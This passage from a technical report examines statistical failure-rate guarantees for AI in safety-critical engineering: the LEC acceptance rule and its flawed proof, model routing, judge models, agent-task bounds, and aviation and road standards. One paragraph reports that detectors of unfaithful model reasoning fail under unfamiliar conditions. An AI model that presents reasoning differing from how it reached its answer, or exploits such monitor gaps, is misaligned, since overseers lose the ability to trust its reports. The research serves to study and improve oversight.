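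Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, requires this pair of limits wherever engineers use a statistical test to admit AI output into safety-critical work:

P(error rate among accepted outputs ≤ α and acceptance rate ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ

Either limit alone is easy to meet, by rejecting everything or accepting everything. Tan also requires a recurring population of tasks, a fixed model version, trusted labels and monitoring for changes. These conditions exclude one-off work, such as choosing the concept for a new aircraft.

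Tan applied the framework to a 17-part structural analysis of a wing spar, but none of the parts used the statistical test. An AI system wrote a program for the spar's geometry, and engineers accepted the program after it passed 23 deterministic checks. When software can check every output like this, developers don't need to know how often the model fails. The guarantee covers only what the checks measure, though, so a spar with the specified dimensions could still be a poor design.

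### LEC's rule for accepting answers

LEC, short for "linear expectation constraints", accepts more answers than the exact binomial bound does, in exchange for a guarantee that holds only on average. Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2026), in *LEC*, apply it to question answering. They first released the method in December 2025. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on n calibration questions, give each answer an uncertainty score, and mark it right or wrong.
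2. For each possible threshold, accept the answers whose uncertainty is at or below it.
3. Add 1 − α for each wrong accepted answer and subtract α for each correct one, where α is the permitted error rate.
4. Use the highest threshold for which the total is at most −1. If there is none, abstain on every question.

The total in step 3 is the number of accepted errors minus α times the number of accepted answers, so the rule is equivalent to

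(accepted errors + 1) / accepted answers ≤ α

The −1 accounts for the next answer, which can add at most 1 − α. If the calibration total is at most −1, the total including that answer stays below zero. With α = 5% and 1,000 accepted answers, LEC allows 49 errors, while the exact binomial bound at 99.9% confidence allows 29 for a threshold fixed beforehand.

LEC is meant to guarantee that the expected number of accepted errors, divided by the expected number of accepted answers, is at most α. Both expectations are averages over calibration sets as well as new questions, so the error rate for the one threshold a developer installs may exceed α.

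Wang and colleagues tested LEC on four question sets, two with text only and two with images, using 500 random splits into calibration and test data. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, OpenChat-3.5's error rate averaged 4.97% with a 5% limit, so it was probably above 5% in many individual splits. On TriviaQA, a trivia set, Qwen2.5-14B kept 72% of its correct answers with LEC and 62% with the exact binomial bound, both at the 5% limit.

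### Routing questions between models

LEC can also pass questions from one model to another. The system accepts the first model's answer if its uncertainty is below a threshold, and otherwise sends the question to a second model, which has its own threshold. If the second model's uncertainty is also too high, the system abstains. The developers calculate one total for the whole system and choose the pair of thresholds that accepts the most answers while keeping that total at or below −1.

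The models' thresholds have to be chosen together. When Wang and colleagues calibrated each model separately, the system did not reliably meet its limit. One likely reason is that the second model receives only the questions that were difficult for the first, but was calibrated on all of them.

With a 5% limit on CommonsenseQA, the system accepted these shares of questions:

| Models | Answers accepted |
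|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B alone | 20.3% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B alone | 33.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, then LLaMA-3.1-8B | 33.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, then LLaMA-3.1-8B | 51.0% |

Neither pair accepted much more than its better model did alone. Routing could still save money if the first model is cheap and answers most questions. Here the 3B model answered only 17% of the questions, so the larger model had to process the other 83%.

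### The flaw in LEC's proof

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, November 2026), a paper with the same first author, showed that LEC's guarantee can fail. In its example, the uncertainty score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the permitted error rate is 20%. The model is right when the score is below 0.1 or between 0.2 and 0.6, and wrong otherwise.

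At a threshold of 0.5, a fifth of the accepted answers are wrong, which exactly meets the limit. At 0.3, a third are wrong. With only 25 calibration questions, LEC sometimes chooses a bad threshold like 0.3 because the sample happens to contain few errors below it. An exact calculation over all possible calibration sets gives an error rate of 20.8%.

The proof fails because it treats the new question as interchangeable with the calibration questions. LEC chooses a threshold at which the calibration questions meet the limit, without using the new question. Ordinary conformal risk control also chooses its setting without the new question, but its guarantee holds only because it requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes stricter, whereas LEC's loss can rise.

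On real questions, LEC's error rate was above its limit in 21 of 60 combinations of question set, model and limit, but the excess was small, at most 0.23 percentage points when the limit was 20%. *SCOPE* (2026), a method for deciding when to trust a language model that compares pairs of answers, has the same weakness because its proof uses the same step. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (Lin and Dong, 2026) uses the same total but claims only that the error rate is controlled as the calibration set becomes very large. With a 15% limit, its method accepted 46.2% of answers on one question set, with 14.3% errors, and 58.7% on another, with 13.8% errors.

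The repair by Wang and colleagues starts from a strict threshold that separate data have shown to be safe. Its safety margin is α times the acceptance rate, minus the share of all questions that the system accepts and gets wrong. The developers may then loosen the threshold past a limited number of calibration answers. Each of these raises the chance of accepting a new answer by at most 1/(n+1), and a wrong answer costs 1 − α. In one test with α = 20%, 2,738 calibration questions and a proven margin of 0.0806, they could loosen it past

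0.0806 × 2,739 / 0.8 ≈ 275 answers

The repaired method can be very cautious. On CommonsenseQA with a 20% error limit, a 32-billion-parameter model kept 77.5% of its answers under the repaired method and almost 100% under LEC, whose error rate was still only 16%. On TriviaQA, a smaller model kept 0.4% under the repaired method and 34.7% under LEC. Learn then Test accepted more answers than the repaired method in 51 of the 60 combinations. It also gives a high-confidence guarantee for the threshold that developers install, so it is usually the better choice.

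When the repaired method routes questions, its guarantee covers only the first model's answers. In one test, the first model passed 32.8% of questions to a larger model that always answered. The error rate was 8.0% on the first model's accepted answers but 16.1% overall, so the larger model was wrong on about a third of the questions it received.

### When another model judges the answers

Labelling thousands of answers by hand is expensive, so developers often use software to decide which ones are correct. In the LEC experiments, an answer to an open question normally counted as correct if its similarity score with the reference answer was at least 0.6. In another test, a language model judged the answers, and partly correct ones counted as correct. Wang and colleagues point out that their method works with any such criterion, but the resulting limit applies only to errors that the criterion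 detects.

If a judge catches at least a share s of the wrong answers, then

true error rate ≤ rate of answers the judge marks wrong / s

This holds even if the judge marks some correct answers wrong, because those false alarms only increase the right-hand side. Suppose a judge, rather than the engineers, had labelled the inspection reports and had likewise marked one of the 1,200 accepted entries wrong. The upper limit of 0.83% would then apply to entries that the judge marks wrong. If the judge caught 90 of 100 entries known to be wrong, the developers could claim at 99.95% confidence only that it catches at least 76.6% of wrong entries. The limit on true errors would be 0.83% / 0.766, or about 1.1%, which is too high to support a 1% claim.

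The 100 wrong entries must be a random sample of the errors that the system accepts. If 0.5% of accepted entries are wrong, engineers would have to check about 20,000 to find 100 errors, far more than the 1,200 they needed to test the system directly. Errors from rejected reports are easier to collect, but they may be easier for the judge to spot.

A judge may also make the same mistakes as the model it checks. Tan cites Kim and colleagues (2025), who found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. Agreement between models can serve as a confidence score, but developers still need to calibrate it against trusted labels because two models can agree on a wrong answer.

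The judge is also a learned component with its own operating environment. *SIFT* (Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors meant to identify whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, using 14,996 pieces of reasoning from eight models. One detector ranked an unfaithful example above a faithful one 77% of the time under familiar conditions, but only 48% of the time in other languages, which is no better than guessing. More than 80% of the instability in the detectors' verdicts came from random variation between runs, so averaging several runs helped considerably. The paper's own detector offers a guarantee that holds for large samples, but it abstained on 51% of cases.

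### Bounding failure over a whole agent task

An agent's actions affect its later inputs, so the steps of a task are dependent, like the images in one landing approach. Developers can avoid this problem by counting each complete task as one test. By the zero-failure rule, 688 tasks without a failure support a 1% limit on the failure rate at 99.9% confidence, however many steps each task takes. Developers must restore the database and other tools to a normal working state before each test, so that one task can't affect the next.

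*Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) applies risk certification to whole trajectories of agents that do security work. Any limit on risk obtained this way covers only the population from which the developers drew their tasks. Suppose they run an agent 20 times on each of 50 benchmark tasks and see no failures. If they treat the 1,000 runs as independent tasks, they get an upper limit of 0.7% on the failure rate at 99.9% confidence. But if the agent always succeeds or always fails on a given task, the repeated runs add no information, and the data support a limit of about 13% for new tasks from the same source. If someone chose the 50 tasks by hand, the data support no limit for new tasks.

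*Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) addresses systems that pass a request through several models. It distinguishes the error rate among the answers a stage accepts from the errors that stage contributes as a share of all requests. For example, a stage that accepts 60% of requests with a 5% error rate contributes 3 percentage points, while one that accepts 10% with the same error rate contributes half a point. Developers can limit the share of all requests that end in a wrong answer by limiting the sum of these contributions.

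Showing with 99.9% confidence that a model gives at most one dangerous answer per million requests takes about 6.9 million randomly chosen requests with no dangerous answers, the same number as for images. For a fixed request, importance sampling can reduce the number of answers needed. Developers who have the model's weights can calculate the exact probability of any text it might write, so they can sample from a version altered to produce more dangerous answers and weight the results to correct for the change. They rarely have such exact probabilities for camera images. They also don't know how likely users are to send each request, so the estimate covers only the requests the developers chose.

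### DARPA's AI Quantified programme

The US defence research agency DARPA is funding work on guarantees that would extend beyond the tested questions. According to DARPA's *AIQ* page, the Artificial Intelligence Quantified programme tests the hypothesis that mathematics, combined with better measurement and modelling, can guarantee what abilities an AI system has, and when and why they will appear. DARPA argues that current tests resemble quizzes for people, and that a model may answer differently when someone rewords a question. The agency is working with the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

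Some teams in the programme develop theories that predict, with formal bounds, how language models and similar networks will perform. The software company Kitware has a $3.7 million contract to test those predictions on large datasets and full-scale models, according to its article *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025). According to Kitware, a workshop paper from the project proposes "evaluation cards" that record the claims and conditions of each test as a contract between developers and evaluators. These cards would make a claim easier to check, but they don't bound a failure rate. DARPA and Kitware give no example of a theory that has correctly predicted a model's failure rate on a new kind of task.

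## How assessors judge such guarantees

Assessors need more than a bound on a network's failure rate to judge whether an aircraft or car is safe enough. Developers of critical systems therefore give them an assurance case, a structured argument that divides a claim about the whole system into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. A safety case is an assurance case about safety. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes assurance as giving good reasons to believe that a system will never cause certain harms, or will cause them very rarely, for example at most once in a million uses.

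Suppose an authority allows the runway system to cause an accident on at most one approach in a million (another invented figure). The developers could argue as follows:

1. At most 1% of approaches contain a series of position errors long enough to be dangerous. The evidence is a statistical bound from tests of whole approaches.
2. When such a series occurs, a comparison with satellite navigation catches it in all but one case in 10,000. The evidence is a set of tests with deliberately wrong positions.
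3. The aircraft stays within the operating environment, or a monitor hands over to the crew in time.

Multiplying 1% by one in 10,000 gives one in a million. That leaves no allowance for failures of the third claim, so the developers would need stricter figures for the first two. Supporting the second claim at 99.9% confidence takes about 69,000 tests without a miss, and the comparison has to work in the conditions where the network fails, which may differ from average conditions.

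Assessors also look for dangers that no component's failure rate includes. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that many accidents happen when parts that all meet their requirements interact in an unexpected way. For example, at an airport with two parallel runways, the network could locate one perfectly while the crew was cleared to land on the other.

### What EASA asks for

Aviation engineers do not usually calculate a failure rate for conventional software. They treat only hardware as failing at random, and rely on a strict development process to keep errors out of the code. For learned components, however, EASA's concept paper of March 2024 says that where a safety assessment needs numbers, developers should provide a conservative estimate of how often each type of failure occurs. EASA concedes in a footnote that connecting probability in machine learning to safety analysis is "challenging"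 and needs more research.

The paper distinguishes the operating environment of the whole system from that of the learned component. If fog is outside the runway network's environment but inside the landing system's, the rest of the system must still guide the aircraft safely, perhaps by radio. If conditions are outside both environments, the system must alert the crew, who then follow a set procedure. EASA expects monitoring at both boundaries, and notes that monitoring is much harder for images than for a few sensor readings.

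Developers have to check for labelling errors, biased sampling and gaps in how well the data represent the environment. The test set should ideally come from real operation and share no data point with the training set. Sharing no data point is a weaker condition than statistical independence, because developers could put one frame from an approach in the training set and another frame from the same approach in the test set and still satisfy it.

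EASA also asks for "quantifiable generalisation bounds", which limit the difference between a model's error rate in development and in use:

P(difference < ε) > 1 − δ

Here ε is the permitted difference, not the permitted failure rate. A network that fails on 3% of its development images could meet this requirement with ε = 1% and still fail on almost 4% of images in use.

The paper gives a classical formula for the bound, based on the VC dimension, the measure of complexity described earlier. For a model family with VC dimension d and N training images, the difference is less than

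√[(d ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]

If d is one million, a million training images give a limit of 83 percentage points, and reducing it to one point would take about 124 billion images. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using bounds from test data instead. About 38,000 independent test images are then enough to limit the difference to one point at 99.9% confidence, whatever the size of the network. The exact binomial bound requires fewer images when failures are rare.

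EASA will at first accept learned components only in less critical roles. Aviation grades software and hardware items from A to E by how serious their failure could be, and the paper excludes grades A and B. On large aeroplanes, grade C normally applies to failures that should happen less than about once in 100,000 flight hours. Engineers could support that figure at 95% confidence with 300,000 failure-free hours, compared with the 3 billion needed for a limit of one per billion hours. The restriction therefore roughly limits learned components to roles where testing can support the required failure rate.

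Developers still have to work out how to meet most of these objectives. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, notes that EASA does not specify the tools or processes.

### Aviation rules in December 2026

Aviation still has no finished standard for certifying machine learning. EASA's concept papers are guidance, although the agency can apply them to individual projects. Its *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, requires applicants to meet every applicable objective in the first concept paper.

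EASA is drafting general rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but a September conference paper by EASA (2026) lists only the first. In June 2026 the agency released a draft third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement. It took comments on the draft until 12 August (EASA 2026).

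The industry standard is also late. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, have had a joint committee on machine learning since 2019. In August 2025 they opened a draft of the standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, for comment. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) then gave June 2026 as the publication target. As of December 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December. Its companion documents, including one on use cases, should follow in mid-2027.

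### A road-vehicle standard

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, is based on the safety case. According to the National Academies, developers must support every safety claim with evidence and reasoning, and update the argument as the design changes. The standard doesn't set a failure-rate limit or prescribe a statistical method. A developer could submit a bound with a stated ε and δ or rely on other evidence, and the assessor must decide whether the whole argument is convincing. EASA gives developers more guidance on which numbers to produce, while UL 4600 puts more emphasis on how those numbers support the safety claim.

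Older road standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, but a network can miss a pedestrian in a clear image while every part works as designed. Bensalem and colleagues explain that ISO 21448 covers this second kind of hazard, which comes from limited performance or an incomplete specification. They complain that standards and guidelines state principles but leave the concrete methods to interpretation.

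Road regulators have not settled how much statistical evidence to require. A May 2026 proposal for UN vehicle rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for "Challenges of AI Implementation"* (2026), recommends defined test criteria and thresholds for AI in safety systems. A month earlier, the European Commission proposed guidance on testing how automated vehicles fall back when something goes wrong. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), the revised text drops references to statistical methods for choosing a sample size and encourages manufacturers to justify in words the number of scenarios they use.

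### Whether a low failure rate is enough

He and colleagues argue that engineers should stop trying to prove complex robots and vehicles safe in every situation, and should instead prove an upper limit on the failure rate and keep lowering it. They point out that after decades of work, no one can show that a car will never crash on real roads, and that society already accepts limits above zero, such as one failure in 10,000 items for robots that handle objects and one per billion flight hours for aircraft.

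Those two examples need very different amounts of evidence. Handling about 30,000 randomly chosen items without a failure would support the robot's limit at 95% confidence. Nobody can test an aircraft for 3 billion hours, so He and colleagues would have to rely largely on simulation, whose gap from reality is hard to bound. They also judge their approach to be as reliable as a deterministic proof, which is too generous because a failure-rate bound, unlike a proof, depends on the operational profile.

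Bloomfield and Rushby consider testing alone insufficient "for anything more than everyday risks". Testing has the same limit for conventional software, but engineers can understand that software's design well enough to argue that it probably contains no faults. An assessor who is 99% sure of that can be 99% sure that the software meets any failure-rate limit, however low, because software without faults never fails. Bensalem and colleagues call this "possible perfection" and doubt that it can apply to neural networks, whose failures are "too easy to find". Learned components therefore lack the main argument that supports very low failure rates in other software.

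Bloomfield and Rushby propose trusting the learned part as little as possible. They would surround it with simpler safeguards, some conventionally engineered, that keep the system safe when the network is wrong. This requires showing that the safeguards don't depend on the same kind of perception as the network. They admit that this is often difficult, because a safeguard in a self-driving car also has to see other vehicles. They suggest, among other things, using several different methods of perception and dividing the operating environment into small parts that are each assured separately.

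The runway system has the same difficulty. Satellite navigation can check the network's position estimate, but if someone jams the satellite signal, the crew loses that check just when it most needs the camera. The system would then have to abstain, which is safe only if the crew can land without it.

Supporters of statistical bounds can also reply that a bound lowers the reliability required of the safeguard. In the assurance case above, the satellite comparison is allowed to miss one dangerous series in 10,000 because the network produces one on at most 1% of approaches. If the assessor gives the network no credit, the comparison is allowed to miss only one in a million, which takes 100 times as many tests to show.

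Bensalem and colleagues take a position between these two. They conclude that existing methods can find faults and improve a network but cannot provide provable guarantees. They propose statistical guarantees for the learned component, backed by a monitor and combined with an analysis of the whole system. Their box monitor relies on the network's own internal values, so it isn't the separate safeguard that Bloomfield and Rushby want. Bensalem and colleagues must still show how to combine the component's bounds into a bound for the whole system. He and colleagues could reply that testing the complete system avoids that step, but this works only for failure rates that testing can demonstrate.

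The National Academies' 2025 report supports parts of each position. Like Bloomfield and Rushby, it concludes that perception based on machine learning will never be perfect and that system designers must allow for this. It also gives the poor scaling of formal methods as one reason verification has to rely on testing, although the 2026 verification competition has since shown progress on large networks.

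Other findings in the report show that monitors can fail. A learned component that checks for fog will also make errors. Detectors of new objects are imperfect too, because a network learns only the features it needed in training and may miss differences that were not useful there. The report recommends that a system act more cautiously when in doubt, for instance by slowing down until it can identify an object ahead. It also says continual retraining is necessary wherever new kinds of object keep appearing. EASA does not accept systems that learn during operation, so each retrained version would need its own evidence.

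Much of the disagreement depends on how low the failure rate must be. For a limit of 1% or one in 10,000, failure counts on independent samples from real operation are strong evidence, and Bloomfield and Rushby's objection is weak. For a limit of one in a billion, assessors cannot rely on the network alone under any of these proposals, so other parts of the system have to provide most of the safety.

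### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Some researchers want more than testing or safeguards can offer, and propose to prove limits on harm from a mathematical model of the world, an approach they call "Guaranteed Safe AI". Bloomfield and Rushby call such proposals speculative. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set out to try the idea in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme led by David Dalrymple. Under the original plan, experts would write a model of a physical system, such as an electricity grid, and specify which outcomes were acceptable. An AI system would then propose a way to run the grid, and a checker would accept it only if it came with a proof that the probability of an unacceptable outcome was below a limit.

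During 2025 and 2026 ARIA moved the programme towards verification tools and cybersecurity. It dropped a plan to fund a separate organisation to develop specialised AI. General-purpose models were improving quickly, and ARIA thought it could achieve more by building better tools for them to use.

Cybersecurity also avoids one weakness of the original plan, because a proof about a program can apply to the code itself, although it still depends on the hardware and on a correct specification. A proof about a grid depends on a model that may leave out something important, and engineers can test that model only against conditions they have seen.

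### A checklist for the runway example

Suppose the runway developers submit the result of their 14-step threshold search on 10,000 images, an upper limit of 0.83% on the failure rate among accepted images at 99.9% confidence. An assessor could check it as follows:

| Item | What the developers submit | What the assessor should ask or conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Daylight approaches to one airport, within stated limits on haze, distance and roll | Do the images cover a whole year? Summer images can't support a claim about winter. |
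| Independence | One image per approach | Do failures cluster on certain days? At 100 approaches a day, 10,000 could come from only 100 days of weather. |
| Failure criterion | A position error above a tolerance that depends on distance | How accurate are the true positions used as labels? |
| ε and δ | 1% and 0.1% | The result meets the limit. Did someone set both values before the test? |
| Thresholds tried | 14, with δ divided among them | This is acceptable if the developers tested only one version of the network. |
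| Acceptance rate | 60% measured, at least about 58% in use | Which images does the system reject, and can the crew land safely in those conditions? |
| Trajectory-level claim | None | The data don't support a claim about whole approaches. |
| Monitor | Checks on visibility, position and roll | It would not detect snow, so images with snow should count as failures. |
| Permitted shift | No condition becomes more than 1.2 times as likely | This keeps the limit at 1%, but uses up the whole margin. |
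| Model version | Fixed weights, confidence threshold and software | Did the developers repeat the test on the version installed in the aircraft? |

Several of these items use up part of the same margin, the 0.17 percentage points between 0.83% and 1%. If snow appears in 0.1% of accepted images, the other conditions can become only about 1.08 times as likely before the total exceeds 1%. Wrong labels would reduce the margin further.

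The missing claim about whole approaches is more serious. About 0.5% of all images could be both accepted and wrong, so with 60 images per approach, up to about 30% of approaches could contain at least one accepted error. The developers can claim the 1% limit for single images, but to claim it for landings they need to test complete approaches with the network in control. At 99.9% confidence, that requires 688 approaches without a dangerous failure.
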